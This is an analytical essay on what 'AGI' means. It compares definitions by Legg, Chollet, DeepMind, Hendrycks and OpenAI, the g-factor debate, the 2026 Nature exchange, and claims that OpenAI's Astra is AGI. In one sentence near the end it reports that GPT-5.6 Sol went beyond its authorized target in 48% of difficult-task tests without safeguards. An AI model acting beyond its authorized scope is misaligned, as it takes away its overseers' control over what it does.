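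A more practical problem is that no program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) conceded that building a practical test from the measure "is not straightforward". The measure's main use now is theoretical. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress in AI as an increase in an agent's hypothetical score.

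### Breadth and levels of skill

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that ChatGPT and its contemporaries already had the property that matters most, which is generality. These models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, handle images as well as text, converse in dozens of languages, and follow instructions for tasks that were new to them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them with ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic one. (Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a 2026 commentary in *Nature* that also concluded that general intelligence had arrived.)

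Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call a system general if it can take on a new task from a description or a few examples, and narrow if it can do only the tasks its designers had in mind, however many there are. They admit that the models of 2023 made simple arithmetic mistakes, but say the models were competent at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", if someone could put the task into words and measure the result. So they seem to require some minimum level of skill, but they don't specify it. They exclude consciousness from the definition because no discovery about it would change how well a system performs any task.

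In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) agree that generality is crucial but also want to measure performance. They don't yet consider a model general enough if it can write code but often gets it wrong. AGI-level comes from their grid, which has one column for narrow systems, one for general systems, and a row for each level of performance above "No AI".

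| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
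| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Skilled" makes the standard more demanding than it may look. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's written English, for instance, only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system has to reach a given level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since no human is good at everything. This makes it easier to refute a claim that a system has reached a level than to establish one, because a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

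*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the grid for having only two degrees of generality. Their own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has several degrees, one of which requires an agent to operate successfully in most human cognitive domains.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that these grades describe how people choose to deploy a system, not the system's capacity to direct itself. But this seems deliberate, because Morris and colleagues want to allow for an AGI that people choose to use only as a tool.

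They also place other definitions on their grid. The systems that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call AGI are Emerging, OpenAI's definition is closest to Virtuoso, and Competent fits most of the others. But OpenAI's definition doesn't really fit on the same scale, because it requires autonomy, which the grid leaves out, and may require physical work. Disputes involving that definition are therefore not only about where on a single scale to start using the word "AGI".

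### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The economist Basil Halperin used this standard when he judged that AGI had not arrived. The paper applies the definition using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on ability tests. It tests ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and counts a total of 100% as AGI.

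GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. It earned the full 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems, and 6 for processing sound. It earned 4 each for working memory, visual processing and retrieving what it knew, and 3 for speed. It got zero for storing new information in long-term memory, which includes remembering a user's corrections and recalling the gist of a story later. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5, so the 57% does not describe its current models.

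Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised economic know-how because they want to measure human-level AI rather than the abilities of a whole economy. They also leave out physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their list with a standard list of sixteen human abilities and finds six missing, mainly physical or sensory ones such as touch, smell and movement.

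Adding up the points can make a system with one severe weakness look close to AGI. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in memory would reach 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, and varies how heavily a weak score counts against the total. At one setting the total is the geometric mean, which would be zero for GPT-5 because one of its scores is zero. So two people could agree on all ten of GPT-5's scores and still disagree about how close it was to AGI, only because they combined the scores differently.

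In a later profile from Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. They propose reporting a percentile for each faculty, comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system could therefore beat the median on all ten and still fall short of a well-educated adult.

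Knowing who is speaking doesn't always tell you which sense of "AGI" they mean. Legg co-wrote the papers behind AGI-goals and AGI-level, and also this newer profile. According to Morris and colleagues, Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI in 2022, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. In 2025 he co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which excludes physical skills.

### Learning new skills

François Chollet, who designed the first of the ARC-AGI tests that ARC Prize now runs, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is different from intelligence. Developers can produce great skill at any single task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. So he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the tasks were from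 its practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

Chollet gives each of these allowances a mathematical definition. The one for how different a task is from practice is its generalisation difficulty:

$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol)}{H(Sol)}$$

Here *Sol* is the shortest program that does well enough on the final test, and *TrainSol* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice problems. H(*Sol*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *Sol*, which is the same idea as Legg and Hutter's K. H(*Sol* | *TrainSol*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *Sol* given *TrainSol* as input. The ratio is 0 if the simplest solution to the practice problems also passes the test, and it approaches 1 as that solution becomes less useful for producing *Sol*.

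Suppose a program learns from two examples that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are "true". This rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one would succeed, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. Chollet's point is that a program prepared for an uncertain future needs to contain more than the simplest rule that fits the past.

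He also rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale. Human minds seem general to us, he argues, because we mostly notice tasks that suit them. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but very bad at finding the longest one, and they can fit shapes together in two dimensions but not in four. So he proposes measuring machines against humans on the range of tasks humans can do. He treats general intelligence as a matter of degree and does not present his definition as the only correct one. ARC Prize's definition sets a threshold by requiring an AGI to learn as efficiently as a human.

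*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, even if efficient learning is a sign of it. Language models raise another difficulty because they have read far more than any person could. This reading should lower their efficiency scores whether it counts as starting knowledge or as experience, but results on a set of unfamiliar puzzles don't show by how much.

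### Economically valuable work

AGI-work comes from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is the only one of the six senses that explicitly requires machines to outperform people, not just match them.

The definition is ambiguous. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. The plural "systems" makes it unclear whether one system must be able to do most of the work or whether a thousand specialised systems could qualify together, in which case AGI-work would not require general intelligence.

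Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value, and that a system creates economic value only when somebody deploys it, which legal or ethical concerns may prevent even if the system could do the work. They doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but the charter doesn't exclude physical work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone but did not define AGI.

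### Four invented machines

The differences between the six senses are easier to see with some imaginary systems.

- The Worker operates without supervision and outperforms people at most economically valuable work, including physical work. But it can't learn anything after its training, so it can never take on a task that its training did not cover.
- The Novice can learn any skill as efficiently as a person can, but its makers have only just switched it on and it knows about as much as a newborn baby.
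- The Dabbler will try any task that someone can describe, and does nearly all of them about as well as an unskilled adult. It learns slowly.
- The Graduate matches a well-educated adult on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, and learns new skills as quickly. It has no specialist training and does nothing until someone gives it a task.

For this comparison, assume that AGI-goals requires the score of a typical adult and that AGI-level requires the Competent level.

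| Sense | Worker | Novice | Dabbler | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-goals | Probably not; it can't adapt to new environments | Probably; it adapts quickly | No | Yes |
| AGI-breadth | No; its list of tasks is fixed | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
| AGI-level | No; it can't learn new skills | Not yet | No; it is only Emerging | Not if most of the tasks need specialist training |
| AGI-profile | No; it scores at most 90% | Not yet | No | Yes |
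| AGI-learning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AGI-work | Yes | Not yet | No | No |

The Worker would transform the economy, yet it meets only one of the six definitions. It fails even AGI-breadth, which ChatGPT met in 2023, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count a system as narrow if it can't go beyond the tasks its engineers envisaged. This assumes that "can't learn" is meant strictly. If the Worker could pick up a new task from examples in a conversation and forget it afterwards, it would meet AGI-breadth and might meet AGI-level, though it would still score zero for long-term memory storage.

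Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, a question that also applies to the Novice. They say it depends on how much time the child gets. Solving a hard problem at once takes experience, while solving it eventually might only take trying every possibility. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. The Novice has that ability, and with some schooling it might become a Graduate.

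If two people knew all this about the Worker and still argued over whether it was an AGI, their dispute would be verbal. But they might also disagree about whether anyone could build the Worker. Many jobs involve learning new procedures and getting to know new colleagues, so perhaps no system could do most valuable work without learning. That disagreement is substantive, because it is about whether a system could in practice have one ability without the other, as we can imagine.

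### Does one property underlie the six senses?

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares the definitions behind AGI-level, AGI-profile and AGI-learning and concludes: "These are not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities." That seems right, but different quantities can still indicate the same underlying property. People measure temperature using the height of mercury in a tube, the pressure of gas in a sealed flask and the electrical resistance of a wire. The six senses might likewise be imperfect ways of detecting one underlying property.

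The best evidence for such a property comes from humans. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor, *g* ("general intelligence"), was responsible. Krakauer (2026) reviews the research since then in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. A single statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. When psychologists design different sets of tests independently, the *g* factors they extract correlate at more than 0.95. These factors also predict educational attainment and performance at work.

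Psychologists disagree about what causes these correlations. Some think *g* is a real capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain, that contributes to performance on every test. Others, following Godfrey Thomson, think that each test draws on many small mental processes and that any two tests share some of them. On a third view, abilities help one another grow in childhood. For example, reading might improve a child's vocabulary, which might then help with reasoning. Each theory can explain the correlations, but only the first implies that *g* is something in the mind.

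Chollet thinks human intelligence is general only in the limited way that physical fitness is. If researchers gave people a wide range of physical tests, the results would probably all correlate, and we would call the common factor fitness, but even a very fit person could not survive on Venus.

For AI the evidence is much thinner. Krakauer treated 39 language models, released between 2019 and 2025, as if they were people taking a set of tests. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Some of this only reflects newer models being better at everything, but the figure was still 77% after he removed the trend over time. He compares this with an earlier study of 591 models, in which Ilić and Gignac found that one factor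 accounted for about 66% of the variation and concluded that it measured achievement more than intelligence.

Krakauer argues that the common factor is now breaking up as models specialise. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The later group contained four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm the change.

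His evidence from the correlations that remain after subtracting the common factor from the five core benchmarks seems weaker. Most of these correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. That makes their average correlation about −0.25 whether or not the models specialise.

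Krakauer notes that developers train their models on overlapping text and optimise them for the same well-known benchmarks, which could explain even a strong common factor. A common factor also describes differences within a population, not how capable its members are. Krakauer cites evidence of a *g* factor in mice, which are not generally intelligent in the sense that matters for AGI. If all 39 models had been equally excellent at everything, their scores would not have varied and there would have been no factor to find.

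GPT-5's profile may be more informative, because it includes abilities that the core benchmarks don't test. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. A person who couldn't form new memories would be unlikely to do well in most jobs. So a machine can have one ability but lack another that normally accompanies it in people. This is only one model, and its developers might fix the weakness without changing much else, but the example counts against assuming that a system that meets one definition of AGI will soon meet the others.

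Some psychologists doubt that general intelligence exists even in people. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that IQ tests capture current cultural values and conditions. Many teenagers now pass calculus classes, which almost nobody could have done a few hundred years ago, but he doesn't think this shows that they are more intelligent than adults were then. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, said, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children's minds change rapidly, which helps them learn quickly and flexibly but makes them poor at long-term planning.

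The subscript test separates several claims here. Let general intelligence₁ be the statistical factor in test scores, general intelligence₂ a single capacity that causes it, and general intelligence₃ an ability to solve every kind of problem. Gopnik and Chollet both deny that anything has general intelligence₃, and Chollet says that human minds are highly specialised. If Gopnik is denying nothing more than general intelligence₃, she and Chollet may disagree only about whether "general" is a good word for what people have. Lupyan and the psychologists who believe in *g* can likewise agree that test scores correlate, and so that general intelligence₁ exists.

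They disagree about general intelligence₂, and they can state the disagreement without using the words "general" or "intelligence". They disagree about whether there is one capacity that, if improved, would improve performance on nearly every cognitive task. If there is, damaging or strengthening it should affect unrelated tasks together. If Thomson was right, a change to one mental process should affect only the tasks that use it. Researchers can't rewire people to test this, but they can retrain an AI system or disable part of it and see which abilities change.

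Gopnik's claim about conflicting abilities is testable too, though finding that the abilities are positively correlated across individuals would not refute it. Rich people tend to spend more than poor people on both houses and cars, even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Similarly, some people or models could be better than others at both learning and planning and still face a trade-off between the two. A better test would be to make a single system learn more flexibly, while holding its size and computing power fixed, and check whether its planning gets worse.

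The argument between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis may be verbal if LeCun is denying only general intelligence₃. If he is denying general intelligence₂, experiments like these could help show which of them is right.

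## Whether AGI has already arrived

Brockman and Huang did not define AGI when they announced its arrival in September 2026. The two sides of an exchange in *Nature* earlier that year did say what they meant, so the subscript test works directly on their dispute. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models have general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their *Nature* reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that the models don't.

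### The exchange in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argue roughly as follows.

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and clear cases such as human beings show what is sufficient. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Depth means strong performance in them.
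2. People have general intelligence, though nobody is perfect or can do everything. So a machine doesn't need perfection or universal mastery either. It also doesn't need a body, a human way of thinking or goals of its own.
3. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines the same way.
4. The best language models converse like people, perform at gold-medal level in olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields.
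5. So these models have general intelligence.

Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, adds that Chen and colleagues considered a superhuman tier of evidence, consisting of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They don't require it, because few people reach it. Other researchers at their university had found that, in conversation, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

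The second step drew most of the philosophers' objections. Chen and colleagues defend it with the examples of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions but never acted unprompted. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that they first define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then call it an "anthropocentric bias" to insist on tasks that involve movement. Story seems right about the opening definition, which itself uses humans as the standard. But the argument doesn't need that definition, since "breadth and depth" need not include controlling a body.

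Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue for the opposite conclusion.

1. "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, together with the autonomous pursuit of goals.
2. High scores on benchmarks are weak evidence of such competence. Each benchmark isolates a narrow skill, and developers often train models on the benchmark or on material very like it.
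3. Very different processes can produce similar behaviour, so similar behaviour doesn't show similar abilities.
4. Outside the tests, models are unreliable, lack persistent goals, struggle with long reasoning, and depend on people to set up and correct their work.
5. So AGI has not arrived.

Let AGI₁ be the breadth and depth that Chen and colleagues describe, and AGI₂ the robust, autonomous competence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues concede that the models of early 2026 "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", so by their own account these models were not AGI₂, and the two sides agree on that. Chen and colleagues say the models were AGI₁. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would presumably grant the breadth but deny the depth, because they think good performance on tests often fails to carry over to anything else.

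| Question about the models of early 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | What the disagreement is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they score well on tests in many fields? | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Do they set their own goals? | No | No | Whether "AGI" requires it |
| Do they work the way human minds do? | No | No | Whether this matters, and why |
| Do their skills carry over to unfamiliar conditions? | Well enough | Not dependably | The models |
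| Do they make confident mistakes? | Yes, and so do people | Yes, where people would hold back | Partly the models, partly the standard |

The disagreement about goals is the most clearly verbal part of the dispute. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thought the Oracle of Delphi example was too quick a reply to people who think general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. The complaint is fair, but more facts about the models would help answer it only if Conner held that a system without its own goals can't adapt well to new situations, which is testable.

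Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse their opponents of redefining "AGI". The history partly supports them, since the book that popularised the term required "autonomous self-control". But the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Marcus co-wrote and the reply cites with approval, doesn't require it. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) also points out that Chen and colleagues start with "general intelligence" and slip into talking about "AGI". If their thesis is about general intelligence, the history of the term "AGI" has little bearing on it.

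### What remains without the word

The most important remaining dispute is whether skills carry over to unfamiliar conditions. According to Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, the evidence that Chen and colleagues rely on includes solutions to new mathematical problems and the transfer of skills between distant fields. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research in which medical AI models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, but became unstable when the conditions changed slightly. These models had presumably learnt something about the test, since they could answer medical questions without the facts the answers depend on.

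ARC-AGI-3 is useful here because its games are new to the player. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, scored 7.8% under standard conditions, and Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 97%. The same list supports the reply's warning about benchmarks. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI test and 81.7% on the second, but 2.55% on the third. All three tests were meant to measure how well a system handles novelty. High scores on the first two predicted a high score on the third for the strongest models but not for Inkling 2 Small.

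Astra scores lower on tests of work outside puzzles. The results that the AGI Society collected from OpenAI include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test for AI agents. These figures don't show how people would do on the same tasks, so they can't establish whether Astra has as much depth as a person. But they suggest that near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't translate into near-perfect office work.

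A harder disagreement is about what behaviour can show. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learnt to sort photographs by whether they showed people, and could then sort new ones. Nobody concludes that the pigeons reasoned as a person would. They also describe a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. Agreement on easy cases can therefore hide a difference. But this difference showed up in the models' behaviour, so the study is a stronger argument against crude behavioural tests than against behavioural evidence in general.

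The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the stronger claim that a look-up table storing a suitable reply to every possible input would pass any typed test without being intelligent at all. When another commenter asked whether a machine very unlike us might perform so well that its output alone would show it was intelligent, Maudlin answered, "No, of course not." Such a table could not exist, because it would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin is making a point about the concept of intelligence. If Chen and colleagues agreed with him about what every actual machine would do in every situation, they might disagree only about whether "intelligence" refers to what a system can do or to how it does it. But if Maudlin replied that they were missing a real property, and he could describe it only as intelligence or understanding, the dispute would start to look like the one about conscious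 mice.

Vannacci, a pharmacologist, objects to the comparison between people and machines in a separate letter to *Nature*. Vannacci argues that we credit other people with intelligence because nothing else explains their behaviour, but that we already have a sufficient explanation for language models' behaviour, since engineers optimised them statistically to predict text. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, would accept AGI if the known mechanism could not fully explain a system's behaviour. But explaining how a system came about does not by itself explain what it now does. Natural selection explains how brains came about, and brains are still intelligent. Leon Bergen, one of the four who started the exchange, says researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

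Researchers can investigate what happens inside a model. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote itself notes in an algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, called this vindicating. So a critic who cares about process has some reason to rate Astra above its predecessors, regardless of its scores.

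The remaining dispute is about reliability. Chen and colleagues say that models invent facts less often than they used to, and that people have false memories too. A commenter at Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually say where their knowledge is thin, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Put that way, the question is whether a system can detect when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers can measure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis put Astra's hallucination rate at 51% on a knowledge test, down from 92%. OpenAI's launch post gave a rate of 4.2% on its own test, about which two Stanford researchers found "barely any details". The two rates are so far apart that "hallucination rate" probably also needs a separate label for each meaning.

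### The reply's evidence after ten months

Some of the facts in the reply soon became outdated. It dismissed AI's successes in mathematics as isolated solutions to problems from Paul Erdős's list, some of them unsolved mainly because few people had tried, and it cited the mathematician Terence Tao for the view that models were mostly recombining known techniques. By July, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000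 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with a great deal of help from AI, proved that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force. Tao described their proof, which a computer can also check, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

These problems are not obscure. The claim that AI systems can't sustain long reasoning is also hard to defend, at least when many agents share the work. The claim about recombining techniques is harder to dismiss. A proof checker can confirm that each step follows, but not that the idea was new, and people dispute where this idea came from. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Mathematics is also a field where a machine can check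 its own answers, and Marcus expected Astra to do best in such fields.

The economic evidence in the reply was weak from the start. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite estimates from 2023 of how many work tasks AI could do, and a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI automation would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The estimates predate the models in question. The productivity gains in the forecast depend on costs and on how quickly firms adopt AI, as well as on what AI can do. Their remark that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns has the same problem.

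The claim that models lack persistent goals holds up better, although it needs care. OpenAI tested what its models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. So Sol could be too persistent in pursuing a goal, but it had been assigned that goal, and AGI₂ seems to require a system to choose its own.

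The *Nature* dispute is only partly verbal. The verbal part concerns goals and perhaps the look-up table, and the rest is about how far the models' abilities extend. One side expected models to fail in unfamiliar conditions and the other expected them to cope, so test results can give either side a reason to change its mind without anyone changing a definition. Such evidence would be irrelevant if the dispute were merely verbal, just as watching the squirrel more closely would not show whether the man went round it.

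Marcus has bet on the substantive part with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. The bet is whether AI systems will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, so they can settle it without deciding what "AGI" means. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI systems can do this, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if they can't.

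### Astra and its critics

The dispute over Astra is messier because the people who made the announcements left the definition of AGI open. Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and thought that people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. Huang credited Astra's success to training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Fortune (2026) noticed that he had deleted an earlier post giving the number as 300,000. Huang had based the March declaration on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026).

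Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which agrees with Huang that AGI is here, criticised Marcus's own use of definitions. It pointed out that he had helped to write a definition of AGI but now appealed to the ten tasks in the bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. This objection has some merit, because Marcus and Brundage took their tasks from two essays, which proposed criteria for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans. A system could fail tasks meant to match leading humans and still match a well-educated adult. But Marcus can fairly answer that someone who declares AGI without defining it leaves critics to supply a definition.

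The critics objected for different reasons. Walsh doubted that Astra had "matched all human cognitive capabilities" and promised to eat a hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a substantive prediction, but it contradicts Brockman only if he expects no such gaps, and he may well expect many, since he calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing." Rebecca Johnson denied that Astra is AGI on the grounds that no definition is stable enough to judge by, but strictly that is a reason to withhold judgment.

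Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed three people who have used the term for longer than most. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, still dates it to the first models that could use language, because they could take on an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet. Each knows the fact the other relies on. If "AGI" is replaced with AGI-breadth in Agüera y Arcas's claim and AGI-learning in Bach's, it is difficult to find anything they disagree about. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do alone, and that it lacked a creative spark. If "creative spark" means the ability to produce ideas that experts find new and valuable, he may disagree substantively with anyone who thinks Astra has it.

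The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. It found that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The candidates include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test (in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain by its design), ordinary psychometric tests, and a test attributed to Steve Wozniak in which a robot makes coffee. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could offer evidence only from earlier GPT models. Astra has not been directly tested on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

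So in September nobody had checked whether many of these standards were met. The AGI Society also cautioned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which a more capable internal model produced and Astra helped to formalise and verify. People who cite the proof as evidence that "AGI has arrived" and people who deny that Astra is AGI may therefore be talking about different models.

### What counts as "the system"

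Even "Astra" is ambiguous, since it can mean the trained model alone or the model together with its harness, the software that controls which tools it can use and what it keeps from one request to the next. ARC Prize's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same trained model in two different harnesses. The standard harness keeps only Astra's own notes between requests, while the second uses features OpenAI sells to developers to preserve the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. TNW noticed that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one.

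Brockman and ARC Prize agree on the model's scores both in the standard harness and with preserved reasoning. If they disagree about whether "Astra" solved the games, they disagree about which of these two setups the name refers to. Insisting that it refers to the model alone would not help, since no model can play a game without some software to pass it the screen and return its moves.

Astra₂ seems the fairer match for a human player, because people who play the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But ARC Prize wants to compare companies' models on equal terms, which the standard harness allows. The lower score may also reveal a real weakness, because a worker who takes poor notes will do badly on any job too long to hold in mind. Whether Astra has that weakness outside the games is a substantive question that neither score settles.

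"The system" can include a model's tools or other agents too. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs, and in a maze game it built tools for finding routes and predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of a model and its tools, because the human players did not even have a scratch pad. According to TNW, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. For the Navier–Stokes proof, "the system" might mean one agent, or all 10,000 agents and the software that coordinated them.

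Some people say the models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and lack only the right software around them. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, answers that if nobody has built that software, we don't yet have AGI. His answer is sensible if "we have AGI" means that someone could put it to work today, but less convincing if the phrase means that the hard part is over. The Nvidia result suggests that for some tasks the missing software may not take long to build.

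A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) went further and doubted that there is any "it" to be intelligent. On this view, nothing in nature separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one conversation with a model from another, and companies drew those lines for their customers. But we can test things whose boundaries are conventional. For example, we can find out whether a football team is good, provided we specify who is playing.

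### Why the quarrel has grown louder

Todd, writing before GPT-6, also objected that insisting we already have AGI is "rhetorically deflationary", because if this is AGI and life goes on much as before, people will conclude that AGI was never a big deal. Todd thinks an AI able to do almost everything a person can would be more like a new workforce than a tool, and might cause explosive economic growth or cause humanity to lose control over events. People who think AGI has already arrived may not prepare for such an AI.

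This argument concerns the effects of using a word, so it isn't evidence that Astra lacks any ability. It also depends on a guess about how people will react. Someone who hears that AGI has arrived might relax, as Todd fears, or might start taking AI seriously for the first time. Refusing the label carries a similar risk, since people who wait for an official announcement may ignore what existing systems can already do. Some of Todd's evidence is also out of date. Todd wrote that frontier models could not beat children at Pokémon, but by July GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed*. Todd's advice about the word does rest on a substantive prediction that systems with broader abilities than today's will change the world much more, but a person who calls Astra AGI can fully accept that prediction.

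Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares approaching AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver leaving Chicago can say where they are going without knowing where the Bay Area begins, because every plausible boundary is still two thousand miles ahead. The passengers can start arguing about whether they have arrived only near the end of the trip, when they have passed some plausible boundaries but not others. They disagree more at that point even though they know their position better than before.

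AI has followed a similar course. In 2015 no system met any of the six definitions of AGI, so people could use the term without choosing between them. The models of 2023 met only AGI-breadth, and each stronger model since has given people with different definitions more to disagree about. The comparison suggests that the disagreement will fade once some system is well past every boundary, just as nobody in the middle of San Francisco argues about whether they are in the Bay Area. That may take longer than the comparison implies, because a system can move toward one definition without moving toward the others. A machine like the Worker could meet one definition for years without meeting the other five.

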